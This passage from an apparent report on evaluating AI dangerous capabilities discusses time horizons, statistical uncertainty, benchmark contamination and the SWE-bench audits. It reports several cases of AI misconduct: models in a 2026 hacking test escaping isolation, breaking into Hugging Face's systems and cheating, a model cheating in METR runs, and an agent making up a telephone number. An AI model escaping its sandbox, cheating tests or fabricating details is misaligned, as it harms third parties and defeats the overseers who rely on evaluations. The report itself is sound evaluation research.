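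Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The benchmarks cover refusal of harmful requests, needless refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness, so the results concern how models behave, not how skilled they are at hazardous tasks. A task is most informative about a model that has an even chance of solving it. By choosing each task to suit the model's estimated skill so far, the team could recover several full benchmark scores from about ten tasks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. This approach would also help evaluators with few private tasks, because each test would expose fewer of them.

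However, the method needs many test-takers. School exams have thousands, while evaluators may have run a new set of hazardous tasks on only a handful of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable their estimates were by splitting their 192 models into two halves and analysing each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 tasks that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. This rose to 68% when they added assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values. With only ten models, such assumptions would largely determine the estimates.

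Item response theory also treats skill differently than an average does. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluators should state their theory of capability, points out that two models with equal averages can get different skill estimates if they fail on tasks with different discrimination. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported score is an average or a skill estimate.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every skill and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. A skill of 1.3 therefore means nothing to a minister or a company board until someone relates the scale to something familiar. *BRIDGE* (2026) relates it to the time people need to complete a task, which also makes it possible to estimate human completion times from models' results.

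### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses human time more directly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

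METR adopted this scale because no existing test was both easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software chores that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security.

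Skilled people attempt most of the tasks first. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid human times and used a time supplied by an expert instead. METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need in her own job, because its testers start with no knowledge of the project.

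The time horizon is a special case of the item response formula in which difficulty is the logarithm of human time. If t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, then:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 H − log2 t)))

Difficulty is measured as the base-2 logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length adds one unit of difficulty. METR's original version gives each model its own slope. METR had also tried a single slope for all models, which Nguyen and Fithian found usually predicted results on new tasks better.

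Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives a success probability of 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so β(log2 H − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving four hours 2.31 times gives about 48 minutes.

The gap can be much wider for a real model. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The first is about 14 times the second, or 3.8 doublings, which implies a slope of about 0.37. The 80% horizon matters more to a manager who wants dependable work. An attacker who can easily retry might care more about the 10% horizon, which is about 51 hours in the worked example, although retrying helps only on tasks that the model sometimes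 solves.

### Where the scale becomes unreliable

The February figure for Opus 4.6 soon changed. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. It also warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved more of the task suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that by April the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

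Lee explains that METR locates a model's skill between easier tasks that the model solves and harder ones that it fails. The interval extends so far upwards because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence about the upper limit of its skill. This happened even though METR had just enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, a problem covered in a later section.

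METR updated its methods in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's position that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can extend the scale, but these results suggest that a time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks may greatly overstate a model's ability in work that requires judgement.

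Horizons for higher success rates are even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They analysed METR's data on 26 AI models, letting difficulty rise with the time humans take along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch had little effect on METR's ranking of models, since the new skill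 estimates, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's original horizons. But it is a reason for caution about longer tasks, where the curve could bend again and nobody yet has the data to check.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it predicted models' success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of economically useful work. A laboratory step that takes three days because cells need that long to grow isn't necessarily harder than an hour of careful handling. Evaluators would therefore need to show that human time predicts success on biology tasks before quoting a time horizon for them.

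The tasks can also differ from real work in ways that matter for hazards. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the suite is too contrived to support the conclusions people draw from it. He relies partly on differences that METR itself lists: computers score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few tasks punish mistakes. An attacker on a defended network faces other agents and may lose access after one mistake. This criticism weakens claims about what a horizon means outside the test, though models that solve longer tasks in the suite have still improved at something. A later section covers how the horizon on hacking tasks has grown.

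### Few runs and few tasks

All these estimates rest on a limited number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its measured success rate is 30%, but a model with a quite different true rate could get the same result by luck. Evaluators often express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. A standard formula gives roughly 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 22% to 40% for 30 in 100. Even ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, so they are far from proof that the model lacks the skill.

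More runs of the same task narrow the uncertainty about that task, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a new one. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs of Zero Energy put its true success rate on that range, under the same conditions, above about 74%. But all of those runs were on one network, so predicting the model's success on other networks requires testing it on more of them.

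Models tend to be consistent on each task, which makes repeated runs even less informative about new tasks. METR makes six separate runs per task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a range around GPT-5's estimated horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard analysis, which treats runs as independent, would predict about 60%.

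Suppose an evaluator has 21 tasks that split into thirds in this way, and the model succeeds half the time on the seven mixed ones. She runs each task six times, for a total of 126 runs, and the overall success rate is 50%. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. If she wrongly treated the 126 runs as independent, she would report about 9 points. Running each task a thousand times would still leave a margin of about 17 points, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having only 21 tasks. Running 126 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 9 points.

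Statisticians call this clustering, and it also occurs among tasks that resemble one another. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a model that can solve one member of a family can often solve the others. METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a family of nine counts as three tasks. An evaluator who writes 50 variants of one hacking challenge gets much less evidence than 50 unrelated tasks would provide.

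### Uneven skills

More tasks don't help if the skill is made up of several abilities that a model can have separately. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current models "jagged", noting that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. A model with a high average score may therefore be unable to do the one step that a threat pathway depends on.

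Results from harmless work show how large the differences can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), based on the company's own measurements, puts the success rate of its AI agents at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. The plain average is 46%. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on each were independent of the others, an agent would complete the project only about 7% of the time. If the user could write the serving code herself, the agent would complete the other two tasks about 28% of the time.

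Researchers can use item response theory to test whether one number is enough to summarize a model's results. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models across their eight benchmarks, a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a good score on some benchmarks went with a bad score on another. Even a skill with a single name may include more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence of two distinct planning abilities.

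Researchers can give each model several skill numbers, but the usual formula takes a weighted sum of them, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. If a task weights two skills equally, a model with skills of 3 and −3 gets the same prediction as a model with 0 and 0. This is reasonable for an exam question that a student could answer by either algebra or geometry, but wrong for a threat pathway, where excellent planning doesn't make up for an inability to carry out the plan.

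A single number is still useful for tracking progress. Scores on different capability tests tend to rise and fall together across models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also acknowledge, so a combined score reflects something real. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to merge many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes how METR used Anthropic's version of the index in a November 2026 report. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That comparison would be hard to make from dozens of separate scores.

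Evaluators can keep the average to track overall improvement and publish a skill profile beside it, with a score for each step of the threat pathway and the weakest step marked. A developer could then see that a model has improved overall but still fails at, say, adapting a plan when something goes wrong.

However, the weakest-step score is biased downward. Suppose a pathway has six steps, the model's true success rate on each is 50%, and the evaluators test each step with ten different tasks. By chance, some steps will score above 50% and others below, and the lowest score will average about 30%. The evaluators would report a bottleneck that doesn't exist, and the model would look safer than it is. They can reduce this risk by naming the likely bottlenecks before they see any results and writing most of their new tasks for those steps.

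## What makes a task unseen, and how is it kept that way?

An unseen task can still closely resemble tasks the model saw in training. If a trainee mechanic has restored twelve copies of the same engine, a thirteenth with a different worn bearing is new to her, but restoring it is weak evidence that she could restore a tractor.

### Degrees of novelty

The thirteenth engine is a new instance of a known problem type, so the same method works with different details. A model that succeeds on such tasks has probably learned the method and not just a set of answers, so evaluators can expect similar results on other tasks of the same type and difficulty.

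A task that combines known skills in a new way demands more. For example, a learner may have repaired fuel systems and electrical systems, but never an engine in which a fault in one hides a fault in the other. Success on such a task is evidence that a model can connect its skills, which matters because a threat pathway is a sequence of different steps.

Familiar methods fail on a new type of problem, as when a learner who knows only petrol engines has to restore a steam engine. If a model can work out a method for itself, evaluators have some reason to expect that it will also handle tasks they never thought to test.

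Some problems have no known solution, so a model can't succeed by remembering one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions that AI systems in a US military research contest found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Success like this is evidence that a system can add to what people know. Failure is much less informative, because nobody may be able to solve the problem.

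In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far skill carries over to problems with different degrees of novelty. They trained a small language model on 1,000 maths problems at a time, then gave it problems that differed from the training set in controlled ways. Some were harder versions of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an octagon. Others combined two skills that the model had practised separately. A third group looked familiar, but the usual method did not work or took far too long.

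On logic puzzles, where the model began at 30%, training raised its accuracy by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had practised and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty but only 8 points on harder problems. The model improved at individual skills but mostly could not combine them, and its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new method. The model was small and is now outdated, so the results don't show what the best current models can do, but they are a good reason not to treat success at one degree of novelty as evidence about performance at the next.

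Novelty is also different from difficulty. A very hard exam question may have had a published answer for decades. A newly found software flaw may have no published solution but still be of a type that security specialists recognise. Evaluators who report that a model solved an unsolved problem should therefore report whether the problem required a new method.

Memorised knowledge can be dangerous too, because a step in a threat pathway may need only a published procedure that the model can recall. Memorised answers are a problem in a test because evaluators use the score to predict performance on other tasks, and recall of one answer is a poor basis for that prediction.

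### Choosing tasks from a threat pathway

A completely new task can still be irrelevant to the danger, so evaluators start with a particular harm and a particular actor. CSIS compares the actor's position to a partly built ladder. A state may begin with laboratories and trained staff, a criminal group with money, and a novice with very little. AI can add some of the missing rungs. Under the guide, evaluators identify which obstacle the model removes for that actor and which remain.

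The evaluators then look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop real people. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of bottlenecks to tests of more general skills. For example, it considered a test of hacking better than a test of general programming, and a test of the hardest parts of hacking better still. It also wanted each benchmark to include the hardest tasks that the threat requires.

Each step usually covers many possible tasks, and evaluators can test only some of them. The learner's examiner could list the forty most common engine faults and draw ten at random, and her score would be a fair estimate of her success on all forty. If he instead picked the ten with the most clear-cut answers, her score would apply only to faults of that kind. Evaluators of AI models are strongly tempted to do this, because a computer can grade tasks with clear-cut answers cheaply.

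Some bottlenecks are materials and equipment rather than skills. CSIS points out that a model may be able to explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium. Tests of the model's knowledge don't measure that obstacle, so evaluators have to describe it separately.

Evaluators can also choose the wrong bottlenecks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds. If evaluators test only the steps that one group of experts considers decisive, they may miss a model that makes a different route practical. It seems sensible to put most tasks on the suspected bottlenecks and spread the rest across the pathway.

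### Proxy tasks and what they leave out

Evaluators often can't test a bottleneck directly because the real task would be illegal or dangerous, so they use a proxy task, which is safer but needs the same skills. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two in-house question sets that Meta uses for this purpose, one on biological knowledge and one on laboratory protocols. The report says its tests don't cover all the abilities that could matter in real use. Even safe questions can trigger a model's safeguards, and one model in the report refused 3–4% of the questions in these sets.

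A proxy leaves out parts of the real task, possibly including the hardest ones. A written protocol leaves out the handling of materials and the small adjustments an experienced technician makes without thinking. A simulated network may leave out defenders who notice an intrusion. CSIS adds that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. These omissions usually make the proxy easier than the real task, so a high score can overstate the danger.

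Evaluators can also underestimate a model's skill at a hazardous procedure if they test it on a harmless substitute that few people have written about. The model may do worse on the substitute just because its training data contains less about it.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a proxy by describing many tasks with a common set of features, calculating how similar each pair is, and testing whether scores on the proxy predict scores on other safe tasks that resemble it. Only a proxy that passed this test could support claims about the hazardous task. As an example of a pass mark, they suggest an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

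An R² of 0.25 is a low threshold, because using the proxy makes the typical prediction error only about 13% smaller than guessing the average every time. The last step, predicting performance on the hazardous task, is the weakest because researchers can only check predictions between safe tasks. The method is still better than relying on an expert's impression that two tasks look alike, and it can reveal when a proxy fails to predict performance even on similar harmless tasks.

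### Methods for keeping tasks new

The most direct protection is a held-out set, which evaluators keep private so that nobody can train on it. But a set kept from the public may still be accessible to the model's developer. When evaluators test a model through its developer's service, their questions pass through the developer's computers. Open Philanthropy mentions that OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems, but that OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the benchmark.

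A private set can also leak through its scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 private questions, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the model will look nine points better than it is, even though nobody has read the questions or trained on them. Evaluators can limit this by restricting the number of tests, reporting that number, and saving some questions for a single final run.

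Test makers can mark every file with a long string of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers filter their data, and a student who copies a question into a forum post probably won't include the marker.

Evaluators can also write questions after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data, so the model can't have trained on those exact questions. However, a new question may closely resemble a much older one. Newer models trained on more recent data may also have trained on the questions themselves, which makes it difficult to compare them with earlier models.

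A computer program can generate fresh variants whenever an evaluator needs them. Sun and colleagues built 40 such generators, which produce maths problems at a chosen difficulty along with the correct answers. But most variants are only new instances of a known type, and Sun and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in a problem often leaves the method of solving it unchanged. A developer could also train a model on thousands of problems from the same generator, and the model would then do well on variants it had never seen without getting better at anything else.

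Evaluators can ask a model to predict the unpublished result of an experiment. The researchers who ran the experiment know the answer, but the model can't have read it. Such results are scarce and expensive, and a model may guess them from similar published work. If there are only two possible outcomes, random guessing will be right half the time. Predicting a result is also a different skill from carrying out the experiment, and the question is no longer unseen once the researchers publish the result.

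All of these methods become less effective over time, so evaluators eventually have to replace their tasks. Replacement is slow and expensive for complex tasks such as Zero Energy, and new tasks haven't had years of use to reveal their faults.

### When the model can look up the answer

A model with internet access can find a published answer during the test, even if that answer was not in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this in AI agents that search the web, using six public sets of medical and scientific questions. They distinguished between searches that found pages about the test itself, those that found a question's wording or source, and those that found a question together with its answer.

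On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the main agent tested found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. It got about 98% of those questions right when it found no other part of the question's source, compared with an overall score of 72% without web search. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical test.

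The effect on overall scores is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percentage points. The agent they tested scored 24.8% on 149 difficult biology and chemistry questions, but 20.8% on the 77 where its searches found no pages connected with the test. With so few questions, chance could easily produce this difference. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers could account for about two points at most, unless the researchers' detector missed some.

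The comparison assumes the two groups of questions were equally hard, which is doubtful. On one medical test, the agent did worse on questions where it came across pages connected with the test (88% versus 93%), perhaps because it searched more on harder questions.

Turning off the internet prevents this kind of leakage but makes a test less realistic, because a would-be attacker can go online. Web access often helps an agent in ways other than leaking answers. On the hardest large medical set, it raised the agent's score from 28% to 41%, although the agent found explicit answers to only 23 of 2,450 questions. Evaluators can run the test both with and without web access, and check the search records for copied answers.

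Disconnecting a model from the internet may not be enough either. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, models taking an internal hacking test in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Evaluators testing models that are good at hacking therefore have to protect the answers from the model as well as from the public.

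### Detecting contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, requires a record of where questions came from before a score counts as a measure of capability. Outside evaluators rarely have access to the training data, so they usually have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

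The clearest sign that a model has seen a task is verbatim recall. An evaluator gives the model part of a question and asks for the rest, or for the official solution. If the model produces a long passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text. If it doesn't, it may still have learned from the item without memorizing the wording.

Evaluators can also reword the questions and see whether the score falls, as it should if the model relies on the exact wording. But the score may also fall because the rewording made the questions less clear, so people should answer both versions for comparison. Rewording won't expose a model that has learned the substance of the answers, because it will pass the new version anyway.

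Another method is to compare a model's scores on public and private questions, as Open Philanthropy asked new benchmarks to do. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 public questions and 65% on 100 private ones. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real. It is good evidence of contamination only if the evaluators divided the questions between the two sets at random, since otherwise the private ones might be harder.

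A small gap is much less reassuring than it looks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines "semantic duplicates", which are training items that have the same substance as a test item but different wording. Learning to solve a semantic duplicate is enough to solve the test item. The team searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found semantic duplicates for every item in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the items in another.

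Developers filter their training data for test questions, but their filters mostly look for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filtering methods on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed about 11% for one benchmark and less than 1% for the other.

The team then split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the puzzles it had trained on, and to 87% on the half it had never seen. Training had raised both scores by more than 20 points, but an evaluator comparing the two halves would have found a gap of less than one point and might have concluded that training on the puzzles had not inflated the score. Training on semantic duplicates of the first half had nearly the same effect.

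Another experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination, with four duplicates of each puzzle per 10,000 training examples. At the end of training, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained on clean data.

The team used a control benchmark, a different test of a similar skill, to check whether the models had become better at reasoning or only at MuSR. Scores on it stayed flat in the main experiment, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control test, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. In programming, by contrast, semantic duplicates from one benchmark raised the score on another from 55% to 67%, and at least part of that gain looks like ordinary learning.

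For hazardous skills, keeping a test set private isn't enough if it closely resembles a public one. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on one virology test but not on a differently constructed one of similar difficulty, evaluators should suspect that it has learned the first test rather than virology.

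### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had widely used to measure progress. The tasks came from problems that volunteers had reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. A model received a problem report and the code from before the fix, and had to change the code. Hidden tests then checked whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else. OpenAI had built the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and removing the faulty ones.

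OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, the company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Another team checked any fault an engineer reported.

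At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that wasn't in the problem report, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI had picked because a strong model found them difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If those tasks really were impossible without inside information, the highest honest score would have been about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

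Yet some models passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the problem report didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the option and the software version that introduced it, which suggests it had learned about the project's later history in training.

To check for exposure more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models: a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the official solution and up to 15 turns to draw out details the other model shouldn't have been able to supply. One automated judge rated how much the tested model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in the strongest cases. OpenAI staff then read the strongest examples that the company published.

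All three models had seen at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from a short fragment of the problem report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file that contained it. Gemini reproduced details of a problem and its solution from the task's ID number alone.

This is strong evidence of exposure, but the effect on scores remains uncertain because OpenAI gave examples of affected tasks, not a count. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes came from memory, they raised its score by about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some may have been luck, since OpenAI accepts that a model might sometimes guess what a test requires. Exposure could also have helped on ordinary tasks, which would make the true effect larger.

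Faulty tests lower the score of a skilled model that has never seen the tasks, while exposure to the tasks raises other models' scores by giving them the details they need to pass. A model could therefore rank higher because it remembered more, even if it was worse at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. It advised test makers to protect published datasets with passwords, and developers to filter out files that carry marker strings.

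It also recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken. AI agents working with a researcher had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers had found 249.

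The best models' pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model fails only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents and the researcher considered broken. One possible reason is that the model had memorized the solutions. Another is that some hidden tests were too weak and accepted incomplete solutions, which makes a score too high even if the model has never seen the task.

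### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Both audits were possible because OpenAI could read the tasks and their solutions. If a developer or institute keeps its tests secret, outsiders see only the score and can't look for the same faults. Secrecy may be unavoidable for hazardous skills, since a detailed task could help someone do harm and a published one soon ends up in training data. But a private test of laboratory knowledge could have as many wrong answers as a public programming test.

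Evaluators can publish a few sample tasks and retire them from the test, so that readers can judge the test's style and difficulty. Evaluators will be tempted to publish their best tasks, so it would be better for an outsider to draw the sample at random. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, a random sample of ten would contain at least one faulty task 97% of the time. Showing that faults are rare takes a larger sample. A reviewer who checks 30 random tasks and finds no faults can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 10%.

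A trusted third party can privately review test items that are too dangerous to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep secure records of planned studies and arrange independent reviews of the methods before researchers collect any data. Their proposal was for experiments with human participants, but it would suit private test sets equally well. A reviewer could publish the number of faulty items and how evaluators chose the tasks without revealing any questions.

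Access is the main obstacle for outside evaluators. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy warned that they already faced serious restrictions and that tighter security would make their work harder. CSIS recommends that the US Congress fund access for independent evaluators, and that developers disclose enough about their methods for an audit without publishing anything that would help with misuse. Each additional reviewer could also leak the questions, so a test that many people have checked may not stay useful for as long.

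### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can partly avoid the conflict by giving a model a long real-world task, which has no answer key to hide. Kapoor and colleagues call these open-world evaluations. They typically consist of one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks and often involve live websites or services. People may step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. Researchers then read the record of the model's actions instead of relying on a single score.

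Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in how it handled the forms, certificates, privacy policy and review process than in the programming. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

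People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. A pass/fail result would have hidden that the agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was only a rough measure of quality.

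Kapoor and colleagues published the full record, which lets outsiders check their interpretation without exposing a reusable set of questions. But a single success proves only that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, and a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 3% to 100%. Other researchers can't repeat the run exactly, and results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents.

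Open-world tasks aren't automatically unseen, either. An agent with internet access may find someone else's account of the same job, and once its own run is published, the next agent can find that too. Kapoor and colleagues warn that repeating the same evaluation a year later would no longer give comparable results.

For hazardous skills, evaluators also can't let a model attempt the real task without restrictions. They can have it examine real software with the owner's permission, as Anthropic did when its agents looked for security flaws in the Firefox browser. Kapoor and colleagues don't automatically count such work as an evaluation, because its main purpose was to fix the flaws. In biology, a long open-ended project would have to use harmless materials and a harmless goal, so it would still be a proxy task.

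## When does a low score show that a skill is missing?

If a learner gets an engine running in front of an examiner, she can do the job at least sometimes, unless she cheated. Failure is weaker evidence that she lacks the skill, because she may have had poor tools, too little time or an engine that nobody could have repaired. Similarly, an AI model's failure on a test shows only that it did not succeed on those attempts, with those tools, instructions and budget. To treat the model as safe, a developer must show that nobody likely to misuse it would get a much better result.

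### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten independent failures is (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 26% at one-sided 95% confidence. (The 28% in an earlier section came from a two-sided formula.) The limit falls to about 3% after 100 failures in 100 runs, and to about 1% after 300 failures in 300 runs.

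An attacker may also be able to retry. After ten failures in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 26%, and at that rate someone who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The same holds for any number of runs without a success, because the limit is the rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance over that many attempts. To be 95% confident that someone with ten attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, an evaluator would need about 584 runs with no successes, or about 58 for each attempt the attacker can make.

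These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the model needs a program that nobody installed, all ten runs will fail for that reason, and so will any further runs. Those extra failures would make the evaluator more confident in a result that would change once somebody installed the program.

### Budgets that run out

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much these caps affect scores. They gave six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets on five difficult benchmarks. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers per run. The table compares scores at the largest budget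 evaluators typically use with scores at the raised budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
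| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the team less than doubled budgets that were already large. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens not helping, since its budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems, and the team gives it a spread of ±11 points.

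Allowing more than one answer also raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, but only 9 when it didn't. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, which is generous to a model that can't tell which answer is correct. Whether this scoring is appropriate depends on the skill. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked, while a novice in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out, or never learn what went wrong.

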